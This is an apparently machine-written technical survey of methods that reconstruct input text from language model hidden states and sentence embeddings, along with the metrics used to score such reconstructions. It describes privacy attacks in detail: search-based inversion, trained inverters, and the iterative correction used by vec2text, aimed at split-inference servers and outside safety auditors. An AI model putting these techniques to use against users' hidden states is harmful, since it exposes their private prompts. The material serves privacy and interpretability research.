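# Trained inverters that reconstruct input text from language model hidden states

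## Hidden states and what it means to invert them

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes only with those vectors. At every stage of the computation, it holds one vector, called a hidden state or activation, for each token, or piece of text. A trained inverter is a second model trained to reconstruct text from its hidden states. Security researchers build inverters to learn whether someone who obtains the vectors can recover the text. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, build them to learn what a vector contains. Nearly all of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which generate text one token at a time.

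### One sentence through a transformer

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it splits "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday" into six tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and the sentence becomes six vectors. Meta's Llama-3-8B, which recurs throughout this literature, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*).

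Each layer updates every one of the six vectors in two steps. For the token "Lisbon", the attention step computes a weight for each position up to and including "Lisbon", mixes transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the vector at "Lisbon". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at "Lisbon" without reference to any other position, and adds its output too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update as follows (with the symbols adapted, and a normalisation step left out):

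$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1}, \ldots, h_i^{l-1})$$

$$h_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token number $i$ after layer $l$, $h_i^0$ is the token's embedding, and $m_i^l$ is the halfway value.

Both steps are additions, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and point out that information added to it persists unless a later layer deletes it. We might therefore expect traces of the original words deep inside a model. But some of those traces may be lost, because the vector has the same width at every layer, and halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons in earlier layers outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. They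 also saw hints that some components delete old information to make room.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. In "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday", the vector at "Anna" can therefore reflect only "Anna", and the vector at "Lisbon" can reflect "Anna flew to Lisbon" but not "on Friday". Only the vector at "Friday" can reflect all six tokens. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of hidden triggers inside a 32-layer model, treats the last position as the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input.

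The vector at "Friday" may not store all the earlier text it has access to. At that position, training only rewards predicting the next token. When the model writes the seventh and eighth tokens, it can attend again to the vectors at "Anna" and "Lisbon", so the vector at "Friday" doesn't need to carry those words itself. How much of the text it carries anyway has to be measured.

### The inversion problem

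A language model computes hidden states at each layer from a text $x$ of $T$ tokens. Inversion means recovering $x$ from the hidden states at a given layer $l$. The problem has two versions, which differ so much in difficulty that a result for one is little evidence about the other.

In all-position inversion the input is the whole matrix

$$H^l(x) = (h_1^l, h_2^l, \ldots, h_T^l)$$

with one row for each token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, set the problem up this way for the last layer, and stress that row $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. In single-vector inversion the input is one row, usually the last, $h_T^l$, and the task is still to output the whole of $x$.

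The hidden states can be arranged in a grid with a column for each token, "Anna" on the left and "Friday" on the right, and a row for each layer, with the embeddings at the bottom and layer 32 at the top. Information travels up a column, or up and to the right, never to the left. All-position inversion uses one complete row of the grid, which for our sentence in Llama-3-8B means six vectors, or 24,576 numbers. Single-vector inversion uses only the rightmost cell of that row, which has 4,096 numbers. For a text of a thousand tokens, the row would have about four million numbers, while the cell would still have 4,096. The length of the text can also be found by counting the vectors in the row, but a single cell doesn't reveal it.

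The row of vectors helps more by letting one recover the text token by token than by containing more numbers. With a vocabulary of 120,000 there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible six-token texts, far too many to try. But the first vector depends only on the first token, so one can run each vocabulary entry through the model until the result matches, and find "Anna". With "Anna" fixed, the second vector identifies "flew", and repeating this for all six tokens takes at most 720,000 trials. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) use this method for exact search in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The method doesn't work with the last token's vector alone. That vector still determines the text in principle, because they prove that distinct texts almost surely give distinct last-token vectors, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

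Published results reflect the gap. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from every position's vector in the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, with a token-overlap score of 86.88 out of 100. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages from the last vector alone. The comparison is rough because the methods and inputs both differ, and the higher score does not predict how much text can be recovered from the last vector.

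Dong and colleagues state the goal of inversion as finding the text $x'$ whose hidden states are closest to the observed ones, subject to the conditions that $x'$ resembles the original in meaning and shares enough of its tokens. An attacker can compute the distance between hidden states, but only an experimenter who has the original text can check the conditions.

### Three ways back to text

A trained inverter learns to reconstruct text from many examples of hidden states paired with their texts. Search-based inversion needs no examples. It tries inputs on the target model, the model that produced the hidden states, until the resulting hidden states match the observed ones. Patching inserts the hidden state into a prompt for a model not trained for inversion, then has that model describe it in text.

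The usual trained inverter has two parts, and the version in *Rep2Text* is typical. A small network, the adapter, converts the hidden state into a handful of vectors of the kind that a second language model normally gets from its own embedding matrix. That second model, the decoding model, takes those vectors together with an ordinary prompt and writes the reconstruction token by token. It may be a copy of the target model or a different model altogether. Training pushes up the probability of the true text, which for a hidden state $h$ means minimising

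$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid \mathrm{adapter}(h), x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The earlier tokens in that formula come from the true text, a practice called teacher forcing. When the inverter learns to produce "Lisbon", it is given the true words "Anna flew to", even if it would have written "Maria went to" on its own. In use, it builds on its own output instead, so an early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of the sentence.

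Fine-tuning means further training that starts from an already trained model's parameters, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, usually on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes instruction tuning as fine-tuning that teaches a model to respond to instructions instead of just continuing the text. Many target models have a "base" version without instruction tuning and an "Instruct" version with it. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a form of fine-tuning, also called LoRA, that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Inverter builders use LoRA when they want to adjust the decoding model as well as the adapter.

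Search works quite differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version in *What Does the Server See?* They start with a random embedding for each observed position, run these embeddings through the target model's layers, and measure how far the resulting hidden states are from the observed ones. They adjust the embeddings 2,000 times to reduce that distance, then replace each one with the nearest real token's embedding. This method updates all positions at once, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues recover one token at a time. Both methods require the target model's weights, but neither requires a guess about what kind of text to expect. Anyone who can search can also check the result by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the hidden states. Users of a trained inverter can do this check only if they also have access to the target model.

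Patching requires the least preparation. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a prompt with a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarise the previous message, and replaces the placeholder's vector with the hidden state to be read. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalises this method. It lets the researcher choose the receiving model, prompt, layer and position, and a simple mapping can translate between two models' vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion point can contribute information of their own, so a correct answer does not prove that the vector held all of it. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. If the output reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have held only "Mount Everest", and the model may have added the rest itself. They therefore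 measure how much each word's probability falls when the hidden state is absent.

Patching also recovers much less. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, gave each method one vector from Llama-3.1-8B and tested how well its output answered questions about the original text, which was up to 64 tokens long. On a scale from 0 to 1, with each method at its best layer, *Patchscopes* scored 0.027, *SelfIE* 0.120 and a plainly trained inverter 0.458.

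### Who holds hidden states without the text

Inversion matters for privacy because hidden states can leave the machine that holds the text, most obviously in split inference. A phone cannot hold a model with many billions of parameters, and its owner may not want to send a medical question to a server as plain text. In the protocol that Fan and colleagues describe, the phone runs the tokenizer, the embedding lookup and the first few layers, then sends the resulting matrix of hidden states to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and picks the next token. The vendor also benefits because most of the weights stay on its own machines.

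The server generates the reply and so sees it in plaintext, but it receives the user's prompt only as hidden states. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to recover the prompt, and that it also knows the weights of the phone's layers. In some deployments an attacker would not know those weights, but in others the assumption is realistic. Dong and colleagues note that in PETAL, where several servers share out the layers of one large model, each server must know all the weights so that it can choose which layers to run. For a long time, inputs seemed harder to recover from deeper layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on collaborative inference in which attackers partly reconstructed inputs from intermediate features, but had much less success with deeper features.

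Safety auditing is a newer route by which hidden states can reach outsiders. Developers train probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to flag dangerous requests or deception. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), such probes often catch a problem earlier and with less computation than a classifier that works on the text. If an outside firm runs the probes, it receives the hidden states. Dong and colleagues consider an auditor with legitimate access who secretly stores them and inverts them later. This auditor may well lack the model's weights, which rules out a direct search. But if the auditor can submit texts and observe the resulting hidden states, it can collect the pairs needed to train an inverter. For audits of AI agents, *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes a defense in which the auditing service computes on encrypted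 representations and holds no decryption key.

Some systems also store hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski mention retrieval systems that precompute and store representations of sensitive documents for reuse. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaks of the key-value cache, which holds vectors that a model derives from its hidden states for each past token to avoid recomputing them.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that next-token probabilities also reveal the final hidden state, up to a linear transformation. The model computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, then exponentiates them and divides by a common total to get probabilities. The total cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is $(W_a - W_b) \cdot h$, which is linear in $h$. About as many of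 these log-ratios as $h$ has dimensions are enough to recover $h$ up to a linear transformation. An interface that returns enough probabilities therefore puts its users in the single-vector setting at the last layer, even if it doesn't return hidden states.

### Why interpretability researchers invert

Researchers who already have the text invert hidden states to measure what information the vectors retain. A reconstruction can be compared directly with the original text and, unlike a linear probe, isn't limited to testing for properties chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues argue for explicit reconstruction on these grounds in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. When a model trained to answer questions about a vector directly gives a wrong answer, it is unclear whether the model failed to extract the information or lost it while composing the answer.

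Their example is a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. A poor inverter might report only that an award ceremony took place, or might fluently name the wrong host. Neither error would prove that the vector lacked the facts, because the adapter or the training may be at fault, as Zhao and colleagues say of their own inverter.

Successful reconstructions also need careful interpretation, because a decoding model can guess correctly without using the hidden state. A model that has written "Anna flew to Lisbon on" will predict a day of the week whatever the hidden state contains, and will sometimes get "Friday" right by chance. Researchers call what the model would predict without any hidden state its language prior. The source of a correct answer doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to know when Anna travelled, but a researcher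 who wants to know what the vector encodes has to subtract the language prior's contribution first.

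## How a reconstruction is scored

An inverter can recover the subject of a text but get the names wrong, or recover every word but in the wrong order. Each measure penalises some of these errors but not others, so the same reconstruction can score 0 on one measure and 1 on another.

In an invented example, the original text is "Maria Lopez paid 240 euros to the clinic in Porto on 3 May", and an inverter writes "Maria Silva paid 250 euros to the clinic in Lisbon on 3 May". Both have 13 words, and for now each word counts as one token. The reconstruction has the right topic but the wrong surname, amount and city.

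### Counting matching words

Write $x$ for the original, with $T$ tokens, and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, with $\hat{T}$ tokens. Position-wise token accuracy compares the two place by place:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_t = x_t]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the tokens at position $t$ agree and 0 otherwise. The Maria pair agrees at 10 of 13 positions, so its accuracy is 0.77. This measure works well for all-position inversion, where each output token corresponds to one observed vector and a mistake doesn't shift the others. With a single-vector inverter, however, one omission can shift the rest of the text. If the inverter leaves out "Maria" and gets the rest right, every remaining word moves up one place and the accuracy drops to zero.

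Exact match is the share of texts reconstructed without any errors. The Maria pair scores 0, as would a reconstruction with one wrong comma. Even this definition varies slightly between papers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces, so its "exact" matches may not be identical character for character.

Token F1 ignores order. If the two texts have $m$ tokens in common, precision is $P = m/\hat{T}$, the share of the reconstruction that is right, and recall is $R = m/T$, the share of the original that the inverter recovered. F1 is their harmonic mean:

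$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{T+\hat{T}}$$

With $m = 10$, the Maria pair scores 0.77 again. Token F1 counts "the" and "to" as heavily as "Lopez", so two unrelated English sentences usually score above zero. A list of the right words in no sensible order can score well. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested an older method that recovers only a bag of words. It had a token F1 of 51 out of 100 but recovered no text exactly.

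ROUGE, a family of measures borrowed from research on summarisation, can take order into account. ROUGE-$k$ counts runs of $k$ consecutive words, called $k$-grams. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues first compute the overlap

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k = \sum_{g} \min\big(\mathrm{cnt}_x(g), \mathrm{cnt}_{\hat{x}}(g)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{cnt}_x(g)$ is the number of times the $k$-gram $g$ occurs in $x$. They then form precision, recall and their weighted mean, which with equal weights is the F1 above. ROUGE-1 is therefore token F1 with repeated words counted as often as they occur in both texts. For ROUGE-2, each sentence in the Maria pair has 12 bigrams. Six of them match ("euros to", "to the", "the clinic", "clinic in", "on 3", "3 May"), so the score is 0.50.

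ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has length $\ell$, recall is $\ell/T$ and precision is $\ell/\hat{T}$. The Maria pair has $\ell = 10$ and scores 0.77.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the precision $p_n$ of runs of one, two, three and four words, then their geometric mean, and multiplies by a penalty for outputs that are too short:

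$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1, e^{\,1 - T/\hat{T}}\big)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

For the Maria pair, the four precisions are 10/13, 6/12, 4/11 and 2/10. No length penalty applies, and the BLEU score is 0.41. One wrong word in the middle of a sentence makes four four-word sequences wrong, so BLEU falls much faster than token F1.

Two other faulty reconstructions of the same sentence show how far the measures can diverge.

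| Measure | Three wrong words | "Maria" left out | All words right, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-wise accuracy | 0.77 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 and ROUGE-1 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0 |

Token F1 and exact match also diverge in real results. When Dong and colleagues ran one of their search methods on hidden states from Llama-2, token F1 was almost the same at layers 2 and 8 (88.22 and 87.86), but exact match fell from 52.61 to 6.05. At layer 8 the method often got nearly everything right except for a few stray tokens, such as "två017" where the original had "2/2/2017". The drop in exact match would matter little to an attacker who wants the gist, but a lot to one who needs a usable password or account number.

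### Comparing meaning

None of the word-matching measures gives credit for a paraphrase. "Ms Lopez settled her bill" shares only one word with the original sentence, although it describes much the same event. Researchers therefore also compare vectors. A sentence embedding model converts a whole text into one vector and places texts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such vectors $u$ and $v$:

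$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and researchers use it to score reconstructions in two ways. Morris and colleagues embed the reconstruction with the model they are trying to invert and compare the result with the vector they started from. They treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof of a correct reconstruction, and an attacker can run this check without the original text. Dong and colleagues embed both the original and the reconstruction with a separate public model, bge-large-en-v1.5, so their method requires the original text.

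In either case, even poor reconstructions have a cosine similarity well above zero. The bag-of-words method that Morris and colleagues tested had a BLEU score of 0.3 out of 100 but a cosine similarity of 0.70.

BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model such as RoBERTa computes a vector for each token in its context. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. With $a_i$ for the vectors of the original and $b_j$ for those of the reconstruction, all scaled to length 1,

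$$P = \frac{1}{\hat{T}}\sum_{j}\max_i\, a_i\cdot b_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\max_j\, a_i\cdot b_j$$

and the score is again $2PR/(P+R)$. This rewards synonyms, but it also rewards errors of the right kind. "Silva" and "Lopez" are both surnames in the same place in the same sentence, so their vectors are likely to be close, and the same goes for "Porto" and "Lisbon".

BERTScore can be high even when a reconstruction gets facts wrong. In one example from *Rep2Text*, the inverter changed the date of a list of shipwrecks from September 1842 to January 1840, and the BERTScore was 0.99 out of 1. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose they tested, including a case in which only 11.1% of texts matched exactly. They warn that such scores do not measure the recovery of names, numbers or personal attributes.

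BERTScore is also an unreliable measure of whether a reconstruction preserves the gist. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues trained an inverter to preserve the gist of its texts, as measured by question answering. Its gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.363, while its BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.348. Training the same inverter to raise its BERTScore barely changed either score.

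### Ratings by a language model

A language model can also act as a judge. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the original and the reconstruction and asked for three ratings from 0 to 5, which they then divided by 5:

- The structure score is about grammar and sentence skeleton. A 5 means the same words in the same order, and a 4 means the same pattern with other names or minor reordering.
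- The entity score is about people, places and organisations. A 5 means that every key entity appears with the same reference.
- The topic score is about the subject. A 5 means the same specific topic with the same focus.

Under these rules, the Maria pair should get a 4 for structure and a 4 or 5 for topic. Its entity score should be middling, because the reconstruction keeps the first name but not the surname or city.

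The judge does not always seem to follow its rules. One original in *Rep2Text* reads "Rob James may refer to: Rob James (singer)", and the inverter wrote the same thing about a Mark Jones. The judge gave this reconstruction full marks for entities, as it did when the inverter replaced the rapper Tyler, the Creator with the producer Metro Boomin. The rule requires the same references, so neither rating fits it. The judge seems to have rewarded a name of the right type.

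To check the judge, Zhao and colleagues had five volunteers rate 200 reconstructions on the same three dimensions. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores fell in a similar range to the volunteers'. It underrated structure, though some volunteers were about as strict, and slightly overrated entities and topic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge is a useful stand-in for human raters at scale, but that its absolute scores need caution, especially for structure.

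The check supports a somewhat weaker claim, because it compares averages over 200 texts. A judge can match the human average while misjudging many individual texts if its errors cancel out. The overrating of entities looks small on average, but entities matter most for privacy, and the error can be large in a single case, as in the Rob James example.

### Questions, names and numbers

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* scores a reconstruction indirectly, by testing how well a language model can use it to answer questions about the original text. For each text, Qwen3-14B wrote one gist question about the overall meaning and one detail question about a concrete fact. At test time a second model, the interpreter, sees only the reconstruction and a question, and has to give its best guess. A judge then sees the original, the question and the answer, but not the reconstruction, and grades the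 answer from 0 to 4. The gist and detail scores are these grades divided by 4. A refusal to answer gets 0, as does an answer that gives a different value of the same type, such as a wrong name or date.

This is stricter than the entity rating in *Rep2Text* and closer to how a reader would use a reconstruction. But each text has only one detail question, so its score depends on which detail the question covers. If the question about Maria's payment is "How much did she pay?", the interpreter answers "250 euros" and gets 0. If it is "On what date did she pay?", the interpreter answers "3 May" and gets full marks. Such luck should average out over 1,560 test texts, but the score for any one text is not very informative. Some questions may also be flawed, because Zhao and colleagues did not separately verify that each could be answered from its text.

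To choose a judge, Zhao and colleagues had five language models grade the same 2,000 answers. Three of them, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, ranked the answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.873 and 0.881. The team used Qwen3-32B as both judge and interpreter. The comparison included no human raters, so it can't reveal a bias the three models share.

Anchor F1 needs no judge. A program tags the parts of speech in both texts and keeps the proper nouns and numbers, which Zhao and colleagues call anchors. It converts them to lower case and removes duplicates. If $A$ is the set of anchors in the original and $\hat{A}$ the set in the reconstruction, the score is

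$$\mathrm{Anchor\ F1} = \frac{2\,|A\cap\hat{A}|}{|A|+|\hat{A}|}$$

The original sentence about Maria has six anchors: maria, lopez, 240, porto, 3 and may. The reconstruction also has six: maria, silva, 250, lisbon, 3 and may. They share three, so anchor F1 is 6/12, or 0.5, well below the 0.77 for token F1. The average excludes any text whose original has no anchors.

Anchor F1 counts only exact string matches. It gives no credit for "two hundred and forty" in place of "240", and it penalizes 250 as much as 9,000. It also doesn't check what a number refers to. The reconstruction "Maria Lopez paid 3 euros to the clinic in Porto on 240 May" swaps the amount and the day, but its anchor F1 and token F1 are both 1.

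Studies of clinical notes use still narrower measures. Morris and colleagues report separately how many first names, last names and full names their inverter recovers, and the Maria pair would count as a success only for the first name. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* counts an answer as correct if it contains the patient's first or last name, so "Maria Silva" would pass. An age is correct if it is within two years of the true one. The study also reports how often a method makes up a name. Accuracy does not distinguish an invented name from an omitted one, but an invented name could mislead a reader.

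### Repeated and identical outputs

An inverter can get stuck in a loop, or it can ignore the hidden state and write the same plausible text for many inputs. These failures need their own measures. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues call both "collapse" and measure them separately.

To measure repetition within an output, they count all its runs of four consecutive tokens. If $U$ of the $M$ runs are distinct, the repetition fraction is $1 - U/M$. They flag an output when $M$ is at least 8 and the fraction is at least 0.5. The reconstruction about Maria Silva has 10 runs, all distinct, so its fraction is 0. If the inverter writes the whole sentence twice, the output has 23 runs, 13 of them distinct, so the fraction is 0.43 and they don't flag it. If the inverter writes it three times, the fraction is 0.64 and they do.

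Collapse across outputs is the share of reconstructions that are identical to the reconstruction of some other input, ignoring case and spacing. If three different texts are reconstructed as "Maria Silva paid 250 euros", all three count. Reconstructions that differ by even one word do not count as identical, so a low rate does not prove that an inverter uses the hidden state.

The repetition rate matters because question answering can miss repetition, since an interpreter can still find the answer in a text where everything appears three times. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an inverter's gist score rose from 0.438 to 0.572 during training, while the share of outputs with heavy repetition rose from 0.3% to 55.5%.

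### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Differences in text length alone can make two exact-match scores incomparable. Suppose an inverter gets each token right 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It reconstructs a 16-token text perfectly with probability $0.99^{16}$, or 85%. With the same per-token accuracy, the probability falls to 53% for 64 tokens and 0.6% for 512. The short texts of Dong and colleagues have at most 63 tokens and their longest has 4,112. Exact match was zero throughout on the long prompts.

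Scores also vary with the subject of the text. Using the fastest setting of their search method, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 35% of texts exactly from C4, a collection of web pages, but only 10% from Wikipedia. They attribute the difference to Wikipedia's vocabulary and less formulaic sentences, but note that a fully controlled comparison has yet to be done. Elaasar and Lopes found a gap even though all their texts were 60 to 80 characters long. Their best exact-match rate was 47.4% for health instructions and 24.5% for general ones. Stock phrasing may explain part of this gap, because a question that begins "What are the symptoms of" is easy to complete.

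The score also depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "240" and "250" agree on two digits out of three, and the Maria pair has 12 matches among 15 tokens instead of 10 among 13. Token F1 rises from 0.77 to 0.80 with no change in the text. Dong and colleagues count tokens with Llama-3's tokenizer, so their results are comparable with each other but not with those of a study that counts words.

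The metrics also treat repeated words differently. Morris and colleagues describe token F1 as a comparison between two sets of tokens, so each token counts once, while ROUGE-1 in *Rep2Text* counts repeats. If the original is "Maria Lopez paid the clinic" and the reconstruction is "Maria Lopez paid the clinic the clinic the clinic", the two are identical as sets and score 1. With repeats counted, 5 words match out of 5 in the original and 9 in the reconstruction, so the score is 0.71.

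The way a metric splits, counts and averages words can reverse a ranking. *Rep2Text* compares its own inverter with one built by the method of Morris and colleagues, on 32-token Wikipedia passages and hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. The two inverters have nearly the same ROUGE-1, 0.36 for *Rep2Text* and 0.37 for the other, but the *Rep2Text* inverter has a much higher token F1, 0.39 against 0.29. Both metrics are computed on the same outputs, and their formulas differ only in these details.

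Measures that rely on a model are even harder to compare. Elaasar and Lopes compute BERTScore with RoBERTa. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a DeBERTa model and rescales the result, so its 0.424 can't be compared with the 0.78 in *Rep2Text*. The judge's instructions vary even within *Rep2Text*. The entity rating for Wikipedia requires the same names, while the rating for clinical texts treats an age within five years or a date within 30 days as a close match.

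Some studies also define success differently. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs prompts from a model's replies and accepts any prompt that would lead to a similar reply, even if it is not the one the user wrote. Published descriptions of experiments are not always complete. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an attempt to reproduce the work of Morris and colleagues, reports that their code is public and well documented, but that the exact models, sample sizes and training settings are missing for most experiments.

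## Early experiments on sentence embeddings

Researchers first trained inverters on encoder models such as BERT. An encoder reads a whole text at once, so in "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday" the vector at "Anna" can reflect "Friday" as well as the reverse. To get one vector for the whole sentence, developers usually average the vectors of all its tokens:

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Researchers call this step mean pooling, and the result $e$ is a sentence embedding. Search services store such embeddings in databases. Morris and colleagues point out that document owners often send an outside host only the embeddings, not the text. The early experiments tested whether the host could reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

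### Recovering a set of words

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained networks to predict the words of each sentence, but not their order, from its embedding.

The simpler network decides separately, for each word in the vocabulary, whether it appears in the sentence. On BERT embeddings, 90% of the words it picked were right, but it found only 37% of the words in the sentences. The better network picks one word at a time and takes into account the words it has already picked. It balanced wrong picks against missed words and reached an F1 score of 59.76 out of 100 on BERT and 74.33 on ALBERT, a later relative of BERT. Training it on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the BERT score only to 55.31.

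Song and Raghunathan also tried an attack that uses the embedding model's weights to search for words whose embedding matches the target. The search worked on a small recurrent network but failed on BERT, with an F1 of 0.87 out of 100. They suspected that BERT's top layer is so abstract that the search settles on synonyms. They then trained a linear map from the top-layer embedding to the plain average of the words' input embeddings, and searched for a few words whose vectors add up to that average. With this trained map, F1 on BERT rose to 49.72.

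### One vector per token

Literary scholars cannot share the text of copyrighted novels, so Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, investigated whether scholars could safely publish BERT's vector for every token instead. Inverting the vectors at all positions was far easier than inverting their average.

They trained two inverters on fan fiction and on books from Project Gutenberg. The first assumes that the attacker has BERT's tokenizer. Each vector then corresponds to one entry in a known vocabulary, so the inverter is a classifier that predicts the token for each vector. It reconstructed about 97% of sentences exactly, and about 65% when trained on 1% of the data, or roughly 27,000 to 59,000 samples. The second inverter works without the tokenizer. Its decoder takes all the vectors of a sentence and generates the text in its own token vocabulary, and it needed more data to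 do well.

The errors of classifiers trained on little data suggest that an inverter learns to recover a word's approximate meaning before it learns to recover the exact word. In a line from *Harry Potter* about how a man treats "his inferiors", the classifier trained on 1% of the data wrote "subordinates", and the one trained on 0.1% wrote "enemies". Where another line has "pudding", the 0.1% classifier wrote "dinner".

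Kugler and colleagues ruled out exhaustive search, because there are about 2 × 10⁶⁷ possible 15-token sequences in BERT's vocabulary. The token-by-token search that works on GPT-style models doesn't help either, because in BERT every vector depends on the whole sentence.

### Writing whole sentences

A set of words can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice" because it doesn't record word order. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) therefore trained a language model to generate the full sentence. Their generative embedding inversion attack gives a GPT-2 model the embedding in place of its first input token, using a linear layer to resize the embedding if necessary. They train GPT-2 with teacher forcing to continue with the original sentence. Later inverters for hidden states also use an adapter followed by a decoding model.

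The team tested five embedding models on everyday chat and on sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset. On chat, the attack reached a token F1 of 53 to 63, against 36 to 41 for the better of Song and Raghunathan's two networks. The gap was small on Wikipedia, at 34 to 37 against 30 to 34. The methods differed more in which words they recovered. Song and Raghunathan's word-set networks mostly returned words like "the" and "to", and recovered under 3% of named entities on either dataset. The generative attack recovered about 40% of them on chat and 15% on Wikipedia, where names are far more varied. For a question about the population of Fresno, seven of ten reconstructions missed the city's name, and most had "the city" instead.

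Li and colleagues also checked how much a language model could guess without the embedding. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same chat data and gave it the first token of each sentence and the preceding conversation. Its ROUGE-1 was 23, while the attack scored between 60 and 72, so guessing without the embedding explains only part of the attack's result on chat data.

In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and came within 1 to 2% of the original scores for the generative attack. Their word-set networks did better than in the original results, so the original comparison probably overstated the generative attack's advantage.

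### Guessing, embedding and correcting

All these inverters get one attempt. Morris and colleagues noticed that an attacker who can query the embedding model can do better, because a guess can be embedded and compared with the target. They stated the problem as finding the text whose embedding is closest to the one observed:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model. Nobody can try every text, so their method, vec2text, trains two models to carry out the search.

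1. The attacker embeds a large collection of texts, five million Wikipedia passages in the main experiment, and trains a T5 language model to write each passage from its embedding. A small network first expands the embedding into 16 vectors that T5 can take as input. Given a new embedding $e$, this model writes a first guess.
2. The attacker embeds the guess, which gives a second embedding $\hat{e}$.
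3. A second T5 model, the corrector, receives $e$, $\hat{e}$ and the difference $e - \hat{e}$, each expanded into 16 vectors, followed by the tokens of the guess. For a 32-token guess, that makes 80 input vectors. From these it writes a revised text.
4. The attacker embeds the revision and runs the corrector again, up to 50 times.

The strongest version adds a beam search over whole texts. In each round, the corrector writes $b$ revisions of each of the $b$ current candidates, and the search embeds all $b^2$ revisions and keeps the $b$ closest to $e$. With eight candidates and 50 rounds, this can take 3,200 queries to the embedding model per text.

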